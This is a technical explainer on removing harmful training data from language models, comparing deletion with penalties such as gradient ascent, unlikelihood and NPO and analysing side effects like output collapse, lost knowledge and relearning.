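# Penalizing versus deleting harmful training data, and the side effects of each

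## What it means to penalize or delete training data

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Some of it is harmful, such as laboratory protocols that would help someone build a biological weapon, or long threads of insults and threats. A developer who wants to keep such text from influencing a model has two basic options. Deletion, also called filtering, leaves the text out of training. A penalty keeps the text in training but teaches the model to assign it a lower probability. Both have side effects. A penalty can ruin the model's output in general. Either option can remove harmless knowledge along with the harmful, and after either, someone who can train the model further may be able to restore the unwanted material.

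### How a language model learns

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, whose probabilities are 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that").

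Training compares this prediction with the actual next token in the text. The loss on that token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the next token is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. The loss is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p approaches zero, which becomes important when someone raises the loss on purpose.

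A model's behavior depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, written together as θ. The gradient of the loss L, written ∇L, holds one number for each parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction,

θ ← θ − η∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After the step the model gives the observed token a somewhat higher probability and, since probabilities sum to one, the other tokens a somewhat lower total. Pretraining repeats such steps over a huge general corpus, sometimes trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning takes the pretrained model and continues with further steps on a smaller body of text, say legal documents or examples of good answers.

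### One scale of weights

Ordinary training, deletion and penalties are easiest to compare if each training text i gets a weight wᵢ in the total loss:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · (−log p(textᵢ)).

A weight of +1 on a text's loss is ordinary training. A weight of 0 is deletion, because the text contributes nothing to the gradient. A negative weight is a penalty, because each training step then raises the loss on that text and makes it less probable. Weights can apply to whole documents, sentences or single tokens.

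*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these options. Its filtering objective is the ordinary one, but set to zero for any document whose average score from an automatic rater falls below a threshold. The paper also tests unlikelihood, a penalty that rewards the model for spreading probability over all tokens other than the unwanted one. Unlikelihood does not fit the scale exactly, because its loss is a different function of p and not a negative multiple of the ordinary loss. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update, is an exact negative multiple. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that a third penalty, negative preference optimization (NPO), behaves like gradient ascent with a weight that shrinks toward zero as the text becomes improbable. All three penalties push the probability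 of unwanted text down, but they differ in how hard they push and when they stop.

The training text whose influence is unwanted is called the forget set, and the text whose influence should stay is called the retain set. Where to draw the line between them is a policy decision that no formula settles, and every method depends on it. For example, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry too.

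Deleting a document gives it a weight of zero in the loss, and *A Unified Framework for Training-Dataset Aggregation and Exact Machine Unlearning* (2026) states formally that a data point with zero weight has no effect on training. But deletion still changes the mix of data the model trains on. Korbak and colleagues held the number of training tokens fixed, so their filtered models went over the remaining documents several times. Deletion also leaves open how the model will behave on the deleted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, observe that this behavior emerges from training on everything else, which may well include text that teaches part of the same subject. A penalty does supply an explicit signal, but someone has to choose how strong it should be and how long to apply it.

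### When each can happen

Deletion works only if the developer removes a harmful text before the model trains on it. Once a gradient step on the text has changed the parameters, giving the text a weight of zero afterward does not undo the change. The developer can still delete a text after training has begun, but only if the model has not yet reached it.

The timing of a penalty is more flexible. Korbak and colleagues applied theirs during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi combined the two approaches, removing medical documents from the ordinary loss and then penalizing some of them at regular intervals throughout pretraining. Most penalties in the literature, however, are post-hoc suppression, in which a short round of fine-tuning is meant to remove what the model has already learned from the unwanted text. Yao, Xu and Liu, in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used this method on finished models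 of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Their forget set did not have to come from the models' training data. They used harmful questions and answers from a separate safety dataset as examples of a general fault, and wanted the effect to carry over to similar prompts. Deletion cannot work this way, because it can only remove text that is in the corpus. Post-hoc suppression is also the only one of these options open to a company that starts from someone else's pretrained model.

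Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the best-known post-hoc method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, fine-tunes the model so that its internal activations on forget-set text move toward one fixed random vector. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. This is neither gradient ascent nor unlikelihood, and it does not fit on the weight scale. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts RMU among the most widely used methods of its kind, and it is a common baseline for other methods.

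### The model that never saw the text

The usual target for post-hoc suppression is the retrained model, which is the model the developer would have obtained by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Yoon and colleagues use this target to define machine unlearning, the general name for removing the influence of training data from a finished model. Since training involves chance, they compare distributions of models rather than single models. Unlearning is exact if the procedure yields the same distribution over models as retraining would, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other.

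Deletion meets this standard by definition if the filter catches the whole forget set, because the model trained on the remaining data is the retrained model. A penalty on a finished model can only try to imitate the retrained one, and the reason to try is to avoid the compute that retraining requires. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient ascent as raising the loss on the forget set in the hope that this will approximately "revert" the training steps that lowered it.

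There are good reasons to doubt that penalizing a model on the forget set approximates retraining it without those examples. One is that a retrained model need not do badly on them. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, it is like fresh test data to the retrained model, which has never seen it. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, that is about 1.3 percent. A penalty that drives accuracy on those examples toward zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. The paper also proves that, in a simple logistic regression with correlated data, the penalized and retrained solutions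 lie on opposite sides of the original model, so doing nothing would have been better.

These results concern logistic regression and image classifiers, and harmful text is not a random sample of the web. A language model that had never read any virology would do badly on virology, but it would get some answers partly right from general biology, and its wrong answers would still be in ordinary English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a lower score on the forget set is not always better, since a blanket refusal can score near zero without resembling the retrained model's behavior.

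The effect of a penalty computed from the forget set alone also depends on the order in which the model was trained on its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied an identical penalty to one of the datasets. Forgetting was usually slowest when the forget set had come last, and the loss of accuracy on a test of school mathematics varied by more than 20 percent with the order. For linear regression, they prove that the gap between the predictions of two models trained in different orders eventually grows exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so the two cannot both stay close to a single retrained model. Giving each order its own retrained model as a reference helps only for a while, because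 the distance between the references is fixed while the gap between the penalized models keeps growing. The theorem does not rule out methods that also train on the retain set, as many practical ones do.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set without necessarily removing the internal representations that encode the information. So a model trained to avoid the information is different from one that never learned it, even when both give equally useless answers to a dangerous question.

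Whether the difference counts against a penalty depends on what the developer wanted. Yao and colleagues state that they do not aim to match the retrained model. They want answers to harmful prompts to differ as much as possible from the harmful ones, and they accept whitespace or nonsense in place of a sensible reply. This would be the wrong target for a privacy request, where the law may demand that a person's data leave no trace. It may be a reasonable one for weapons knowledge, where a developer could even want the model to be worse at the subject than if it had never been trained on it. For large models, the retrained model is usually unavailable for comparison. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that it cannot serve as a direct reference there, and restates the goal as losing the memorized content while preserving everything else.

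### Knowledge and behavior

So far "harmful text" has covered both unwanted knowledge and unwanted behavior. Laboratory protocols for reconstructing a virus are an example of unwanted knowledge. They fall within the scope of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that tests for such knowledge of biological, cyber and chemical hazards. Toxic speech is an example of unwanted behavior. Korbak and colleagues adopt a definition of it that begins with "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment". A model may be able to produce or recognize an insult and still be unlikely to use one, but it cannot supply a protocol it doesn't know, however a user phrases the request.

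The distinction seems to matter inside the model as well. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) applied a variant of RMU, an objective designed for dangerous knowledge, to toxicity in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 percent. An objective designed for toxicity, which acts on signals of it at several depths of the network, reduced it by 6 to 24 percent. They take this as evidence that the two are different problems, but their other results weaken the contrast. On the dangerous-knowledge task, standard RMU clearly improved on the untreated model for only one of the four models, as measured by a score combining forgetting with retained ability. Because RMU often fails at its intended task, its small effect on toxicity is weak evidence that toxicity is a different kind of problem. It is safer to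 conclude that a result about toxicity should not be assumed to hold for virology, or the reverse.

### Three side effects and their measures

Broken output is the most visible side effect. A penalized model may begin to produce gibberish or repeat one character, even in reply to harmless prompts. When this breakdown is general, it is called collapse. Yao and colleagues measure the fluency of generated text by its perplexity, roughly how hard it is for another language model to predict, and its diversity by the share of distinct tokens. Perplexity alone would be misleading because a long run of one character is easy to predict, so they record fluency as not meaningful when more than 80 percent of the output is a single repeated character.

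When a model loses harmless knowledge, the damage is easier to overlook because the model still writes well. Researchers look for it by testing the model on subjects at increasing distance from the forget set. Glarou and Jaggi, whose forget set is medical, measure the loss on biology, the nearest subject, and on more distant general text. They report both as differences from an unfiltered baseline, which is the same model trained normally on all the data. Li and colleagues use exam questions in virology and college biology. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that fully testing what a model retains would require probing every fact outside the forget target, and nobody has a list of those facts. Finding no damage in a few neighboring subjects is therefore weaker evidence than finding some.

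The last side effect is relearning, in which suppressed knowledge or behavior returns when someone later fine-tunes the model on related or even unrelated text. The natural measure is how much training this takes. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune each model on medical papers and count the tokens until its loss on unseen medical papers falls to that of the unfiltered baseline. They give the attacker the learning rate that gets there fastest, so that a poorly tuned attack doesn't make a model look more robust than it is. Equal token counts can have different causes, though. Fine-tuning may uncover knowledge that post-hoc suppression left in the parameters, whereas a model whose developer deleted the text has to learn most of it for the first time.

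## How gradient ascent and unlikelihood lower probabilities

At a single position in a text, gradient ascent and unlikelihood update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size of the update. Over a whole document, that difference determines which words each method penalizes most.

### One step at one position

The scores that softmax turns into probabilities have a name, logits. If zⱼ is the logit of token j, the token's probability is

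pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Call the unwanted token u and its probability p. The ordinary loss on it is

−log p = −zᵤ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

This loss changes at the rate p − 1 as zᵤ grows, and at the rate pⱼ as the logit of any other token j grows. An ordinary training step of size 1 moves against these rates, so it raises zᵤ by 1 − p and lowers each other logit by pⱼ. Gradient ascent reverses the signs:

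zᵤ changes by −(1 − p), and every other zⱼ by +pⱼ.

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). By the chain rule, its rate of change in zᵤ is 1/(1 − p) times p(1 − p), which is simply p. For any other logit the rate is 1/(1 − p) times −p·pⱼ. A step of size 1 against this gradient gives:

zᵤ changes by −p, and every other zⱼ by +pⱼ · p/(1 − p).

Each of these changes is the ascent change multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of the unwanted token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues derived the same factor when they introduced the loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019).

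The example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, the first of which is unwanted. The table shows one step of each penalty, applied directly to the logits, from two starting points.

| Probabilities before | Penalty | Change in the logits | Probabilities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Ascent | −0.3, +0.2, +0.1 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Unlikelihood | −0.7, +0.47, +0.23 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 |
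| 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | Ascent | −0.99, +0.66, +0.33 | 0.002, 0.734, 0.264 |
| 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | Unlikelihood | −0.01, +0.007, +0.003 | 0.010, 0.661, 0.329 |

When the unwanted token is the model's most likely output, unlikelihood pushes its probability down more than twice as hard as ascent does. When the token is already nearly impossible, unlikelihood almost stops pushing, while ascent pushes harder than it did on the likely token. The two push equally hard when the token's probability is p = 1/2. Ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model would hardly ever produce, and least on those it is almost certain to produce.

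Ascent can also shift probability between tokens that were not targets. In the third row of the table, the step took less than one percentage point from the unwanted token but moved almost seven points from the third token to the second. This happens because ascent raises the logit of every other token by that token's own probability, so the most probable of those tokens gains on the rest.

*CE-U* (2025) objects to ascent on these grounds and argues that a penalty should correct confident predictions strongly and leave doubtful ones alone. It instead trains the model toward a target distribution, made by removing the unwanted token from the model's own prediction and scaling up the other probabilities to sum to one. The logit gradient of that loss is exactly the unlikelihood gradient, so each unlikelihood step can also be understood as ordinary training toward what the model would have predicted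 if the unwanted token did not exist.

### Repeated steps

The two penalties also lower probabilities at very different rates. Suppose there are only two tokens and the steps are small, and measure training by the sum of the step sizes. To bring the unwanted token from a probability of 0.99 down to 0.5, ascent needs a total of about 51, and unlikelihood about 2.8. From 0.5 down to 0.01, ascent needs about 2.8 and unlikelihood about 51. Ascent starts slowly on text the model knows well, then speeds up and never slows down again. If training continued from 0.5 for a total of 100, ascent would leave the token with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, while unlikelihood would leave it at about 0.005.

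*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) makes the same point formally. Under gradient ascent, the gradient on the unwanted logit does not shrink as p goes to zero, and the objective has no minimum where training could settle. The paper excludes plain ascent from its comparison of 14 unlearning methods, calling it a degenerate case rather than a method. The unlikelihood loss has a lower bound of zero, which it approaches as the token's probability goes to zero.

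As p approaches one, the unlikelihood loss goes to infinity, but its push on the logits never exceeds one in either direction. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the gradients on the other tokens explode, because they contain the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 0.99 and has no upper limit. But this factor multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which total only 0.01 when p is 0.99, so their combined push is 99 × 0.01, or 0.99.

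A token with a probability of 0.99 contributes almost nothing to ordinary training but nearly the maximum to unlikelihood training. To address this problem, the paper gives the unlikelihood term a weight of only 0.0001. That weight beat 0.0003 and 0.0005 in tests on two mathematics competitions, but 0.0003 did worst on both, so the results don't show a steady benefit from making the term smaller.

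### Adding up the positions in a text

Nobody trains logits directly. A training step changes the parameters, which all positions in the text share, and the logits move as a result. Let gₜ be the parameter change that ascent would make for the token at position t alone. The total change is then

Δθ = Σₜ wₜ gₜ,

where wₜ is 1 for ascent and pₜ/(1 − pₜ) for unlikelihood. If the text had one position, the weight would only make the step longer or shorter. With many positions, the gₜ point in different directions, and changing their weights turns the sum.

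Ascent and unlikelihood can move the model in different directions over a whole text, even though they push in the same direction at each token. Suppose the two cases in the table are two positions in one text. Ascent pushes 3.3 times harder where the unwanted token has a probability of 0.01 than where it has a probability of 0.7, while unlikelihood pushes 70 times harder at the 0.7 position. If the two positions depended on separate, equally sensitive parameters, the total steps would be about 72 degrees apart.

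The effect on a real document depends on which of its tokens are predictable. In a laboratory protocol, commas, articles and the second halves of split words usually have a high probability, while a particular reagent or temperature has a low one unless the model has memorized it. Gradient ascent therefore penalizes most heavily the details the model did not know, where there is little to remove. Unlikelihood penalizes the details it did know, but penalizes the grammar around them equally. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model away from flawed reasoning, rejects standard unlikelihood on the grounds that the penalty falls on punctuation and spaces and makes the model unlearn how to use them. Neither method's weighting depends on whether a token is harmful, so a developer who wants to penalize only the harmful tokens has to mark them by some other means.

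Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, offer some evidence that the weighting matters in practice. They write the ascent gradient as 1/p times the gradient of p, and attribute the damage that ascent does to other text to the factor 1/p. Taken alone, that factor exaggerates the problem, because the gradient of p shrinks almost as fast as 1/p grows, and their product at the logit is 1 − p. But they are right that ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by p^α. With α = 1, and the weight held fixed during each step, the push on the unwanted logit becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

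Wang and colleagues tested plain and weighted gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B with data from *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. To measure side effects, they took the dot product of the penalty's gradient and the gradient of the loss on other text, which estimates how much a penalty step raises that loss. Under plain ascent, the estimated harm to performance on other text was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and rose and fell with it. Under the weighted version, the harm was much smaller than the effect on the forget set. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the step's direction, because the weights also reduce the step's size. Wang and colleagues compare the mechanism to early stopping, and find that even plain ascent can do more good than harm if it doesn't go too far.

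Other losses, including NPO, also reduce the weight on text as the model becomes less likely to produce it. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives larger weights to tokens the model still predicts confidently and smaller weights to tokens already suppressed.

### Unlikelihood as a cure for repetition

Both penalties were first developed for purposes other than removing dangerous knowledge. Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood to reduce repetition in language models. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by greedy search, which always picks the most probable next token. In the continuations, 44 percent of four-word sequences repeated earlier ones, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. They attributed this to the standard training loss, which rewards giving the true next word a high probability but depends little on which word ranks first.

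Their token-level version keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty at every position:

loss at position t = −log p(true next token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where the sum runs over every token c that has already appeared in the passage, except the true next one. These earlier tokens are the likeliest repeats, and no one has to label them. The ordinary loss and the penalty work together here. With α = 1 and one penalized token, the combined step raises all the other tokens whenever the penalized one has a probability above one half, and still raises the true next token most.

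Repetition builds up in text the model writes itself, but token-level training shows it only human text. The sequence-level version therefore has the model continue a 50-token passage for 100 tokens, then penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence. This training took only 1,500 updates, about half with this penalty and the rest with the loss from the original training.

With greedy search, the token-level penalty reduced repeated sequences from 44 to 28 percent. Sequence-level fine-tuning of the ordinary model reduced them to 14 percent, and both together to 6 percent. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the best, the rate was 52 percent for the ordinary model but only 1.3 percent for the model with both penalties. Perplexity on real text rose only slightly with both penalties, from 25.6 to 26.7, and fell slightly with the sequence-level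 one alone. Crowdworkers preferred the output of the model with both penalties to the ordinary model's in 82 percent of comparisons.

These results show that a penalty can change a model's behavior without ruining the model, though the conditions were favorable. At every position in the human text, the ordinary loss trained the model toward a correct token that was different from the penalized ones. When a developer penalizes a harmful document, the next token in the text is the unwanted one, and the loss includes no target to replace it.

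Choosing what to penalize is harder for other faults. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) reports that Li and colleagues extended unlikelihood in 2020 to self-contradictory dialogue, using examples of contradictions. Lagutin and colleagues suggest that such examples can be hard to construct for a property like toxicity, which may belong to a whole sentence rather than to any particular word. They added reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the whole output. They tested the combination only on repetition and left toxicity to future work. In a small GPT-2 model, it reduced repeats from 5.6 percent with unlikelihood alone to less than 1 percent.

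### Ascent on memorized text

Gradient ascent came to language models through work on privacy. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted to remove particular passages that a model could reproduce verbatim, without retraining it. They reversed the sign of the ordinary loss and fine-tuned GPT-Neo models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on 32 passages at a time, with no retain set. Each passage was 200 tokens long and known to be easy to extract from these models.

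Gradient ascent has no natural end, so it needs a stopping rule. Under one rule, a set of passages counts as forgotten once the model does no better on them than on text it has never seen, by two measures. These are the share of tokens the model predicts correctly and how much of a passage it reproduces, in runs of ten tokens, when given the beginning.

| Model | Tokens predicted correctly, before → after | Average of nine benchmarks | Dialogue score | Passes over the 32 passages |
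|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 77% → 27% | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 92% → 30% | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7B | 93% → 31% | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The largest model lost almost nothing, while the smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. The middle model was also harmed, but the nine benchmarks didn't show it. The last column helps explain why such a crude method worked. Each update used all 32 passages, so one pass was one update, and the largest model needed about eleven. Gradient ascent can damage a model because it keeps lowering probabilities without limit, but so few updates left little time for that.

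The good result also depended on how many passages were penalized at once and what kind of text they contained. When Jang and colleagues penalized 128 passages at once, models of every size got substantially worse. Splitting the same 128 into four groups of 32, and finishing each group before starting the next, avoided nearly all of the harm. After ten updates on eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points on the benchmark average if the passages were corporate emails, and 4.5 points if they were from patents. Jang and colleagues suggest that forgetting structured text such as lists and code harms a model less than forgetting plain English prose. If so, hazardous knowledge would probably be harder to remove without harming the model, because much of it is in scientific prose and it fills far more than 128 passages.

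### Ascent on harmful answers

A year later, Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent to stop harmful answers rather than the recitation of training text. Their forget set contained harmful question-and-answer pairs, and they reversed the loss on the answers only, which worked much better than penalizing the questions too. They found that the loss on the forget set was a poor guide to progress. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept giving harmful answers to harmful questions until about 1,000 batches.

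The logit arithmetic suggests why. Making one improbable word a trillion times less probable adds almost 28 to the loss on that word, but it hardly changes what the model writes, and the model can still phrase a harmful answer in many other ways. A developer who watched only the loss would therefore stop too early. But by 1,000 batches of plain ascent, the model was also producing nonsense in reply to harmless questions.

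Yao and colleagues therefore combined three terms. The first is gradient ascent on the harmful answers. The second trains the model to give randomly chosen, unrelated answers to the harmful questions. It supplies replacement answers, which ascent does not, and it helps where the gradient is close to zero. Ascent barely changes the loss there, because a small step raises it by roughly the step size times the squared length of the gradient. The third term keeps the model's behavior on normal questions close to the original.

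With the first and third terms alone, the share of harmful answers to questions outside the forget set fell from about 52 percent to between 1 and 4 percent on three models. With the random answers added, it was 3 to 7 percent. Adding them also changed the smallest model's output from near-constant repetition to varied text, but had the opposite effect on Llama-2-7B. For comparison, the smallest model was also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of tuning a model on people's judgments of its answers. This left 7.5 percent of the answers harmful, while gradient ascent left 3 percent and took about 2 percent as much computing time.

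That comparison favors ascent because it counts a blank reply as harmless, while a model trained on human feedback is also supposed to be useful. Yao and colleagues narrowed the gap by replacing the random answers with a fixed refusal. The smallest model still gave harmful answers only 3 percent of the time, and its output stayed varied.

### Terms that hold the rest of the model in place

Later work usually pairs ascent with one of two counterweights. Writing L_F for the average ordinary loss on the forget set and L_R for that on the retain set, the simpler combination is

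L = −L_F + λ L_R,

where λ is a weight the developer chooses. *TOFU* calls this gradient difference and credits it to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues. The other combination replaces L_R with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

L = −L_F + λ · average KL(original model ‖ current model),

with the average taken over the positions in the retain set. Zhang and colleagues compare both with plain ascent.

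The ordinary retain loss and the KL term both counteract ascent, but they change the logits differently. A step on the ordinary loss raises the observed token's logit by 1 − p and lowers the others, whether or not the model has changed. A step on the KL term changes each logit by the original probability minus the current one, so the change is zero at the start and grows only as the model drifts. If a token's probability was originally 0.7 and ascent elsewhere has lowered it to 0.6, the KL term raises its logit by 0.1. The KL term also uses the original probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas the ordinary loss uses only the observed token. This may be why Yao and colleagues found that the ordinary loss on normal data did not preserve performance well and that the KL term did better. They also warn that the normal data should have the same format as the harmful data.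 Otherwise the model can learn to tell questions from book text, for instance, and behave badly on every question.

Adding a KL term does not make ascent safe. Ascent's push on a token never fades, but the KL term exerts no push while the model is undamaged, so it can balance ascent only after the model has moved away from the original on the retain set. This is consistent with *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which observes that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates and still degrades the model overall. When the imbalance is severe, the model collapses. Raising λ reduces the damage needed to balance ascent but does not remove it, unless the forget set and the retain set depend on separate parameters.

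The effect of the imbalance seems to depend on how much ordinary training surrounds the penalty. Glarou and Jaggi, who alternate ascent with pretraining on the retain set, compared ascent with six other penalties in a 113-million-parameter model. One of the six stops penalizing any token that has become less probable than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, a limit that ascent lacks. Plain ascent still gave the best trade-off between resistance to relearning and loss on general text, but they did not test unlikelihood.

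## Gibberish, repetition and the losses designed to prevent them

A penalty lowers the probability of an unwanted token without specifying a replacement, so the model's existing predictions largely determine which tokens become more likely. If training with the penalty continues too long, the model's output can collapse into gibberish or repetition.

### Where the probability goes

Ascent raises each harmless token's logit by that token's own probability, but softmax then rescales them all. For a small step, a harmless token j becomes more probable only if

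pⱼ > Σ pₖ² − p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all the harmless tokens and p is the probability of the unwanted one. If p is above one half, the right side is negative, so every harmless token gains. If p is close to zero and the model strongly favors one harmless token, usually only that token passes the test, and all the others lose.

The table shows two ascent steps of size 1 on the logits of a four-token vocabulary.

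| Token | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.951 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Unwanted | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

The probability of the most likely token rose by 15 percentage points. Only one of those points came from the unwanted token, and the other 14 came from two tokens that the penalty was not meant to affect.

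Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in logistic regression, penalizing a label lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. They add that the effect tends to be stronger when the prediction is already concentrated on a few labels, or when the penalized label is already unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland experimented with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They applied it to Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. Rejected answers, preferred answers and paraphrases of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's top choice at every position in each preferred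 answer. The average log-probability of those top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the preferred answers made under ordinary fine-tuning. Such a sharp distribution makes repeated phrases easier to sample, which they suggest may explain repetitive output.

Their remedy is to train the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before starting DPO, so that the penalty falls on text the model is likely to produce. The extra training made the model slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 percent. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the penalty once a rejected answer has become very improbable.

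If the same holds for harmful documents, a penalty on passages the model has memorized should do the least damage at the start. Squeezing would begin later, once gradient ascent has made the passages improbable and continues to lower their probability. For a harmful document to which the model already assigns low probability, squeezing would begin immediately.

Penalizing text that the model itself has just written should cause less squeezing, because a model's own samples are usually text to which it assigns high probability. But *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found side effects there too, in a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's correct solutions to mathematics problems and penalizes its incorrect ones. Some correct solutions became less likely after an update, especially when the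 penalized solutions were nearly right and shared steps with them. Removing the penalties lowered one model's average performance by 1.3 percent. Weakening the penalties on the shared steps worked better than leaving them at full strength or removing them all.

### Why ascent does not settle

Squeezing explains the direction of the damage. Its size depends on how long the penalty keeps pushing, and Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why ascent never stops. In such a classifier, each label l has a weight vector θₗ, and its logit on an input x is the dot product θₗ·x. For an example with label l and current probability p, an ascent step changes the vector by

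−η(1 − p)x.

Once the classifier has forgotten the example, p is close to zero and the change at each step from then on is almost exactly −ηx. After t such steps, the logit of l on that example has fallen by about ηt‖x‖², although the classifier had already stopped predicting l before they began.

The same steps also affect other inputs. On an input x′, the logit of l changes by about −ηt(x·x′), so it keeps falling wherever x′ resembles x. The vector of the most likely alternative to l grows by nearly ηx per step, which raises that label's logit on the same inputs. In a language model, the input to the last layer is an internal vector computed from the preceding text. Harmful and harmless passages in the same language presumably produce similar vectors, so useless steps on harmful passages can damage the model's predictions on harmless ones.

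Zhang and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. They measured forgetting by "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test comparing the model's answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although a high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference. A separate score, "model utility", measures performance on the remaining authors and general knowledge.

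Under plain ascent, utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, because the penalized model began to produce gibberish, while the retrained model gives fluent wrong answers. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. At 5 and 10 percent, it never reached 0.05. Adding a loss on the retain set did not prevent the decline. Stopping early would help, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern. Glarou and Jaggi found that ascent can remain stable if ordinary pretraining continues between the penalty steps.

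### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimization (NPO) from DPO. Let r be the probability of a text under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, with r₊ for a preferred answer and r₋ for a rejected one. The DPO loss on a pair of answers is

−(1/β) log σ(β log r₊ − β log r₋),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. A forget set contains only rejected text, so NPO drops the preferred term. With a factor of 2 for convenience, this leaves

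L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β).

Unlike the ascent loss, this one cannot fall below zero. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of the text is

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

The same derivative is 1 for ascent, so NPO's gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by this weight. The weight starts at 1, when r = 1, and approaches zero as r does.

| r | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
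|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because r refers to a whole answer. A 50-token answer reaches r = 10⁻¹⁰ when each token's probability has fallen to about 63 percent of its original value.

As β goes to zero, r^β goes to 1 for any fixed r, so the weight goes to 1 and NPO becomes ascent. For small β, r^β is about 1 + β log r, so the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log r. This differs from the ascent loss only by (2/β) log 2 and the original model's log-probability, neither of which depends on the parameters being trained.

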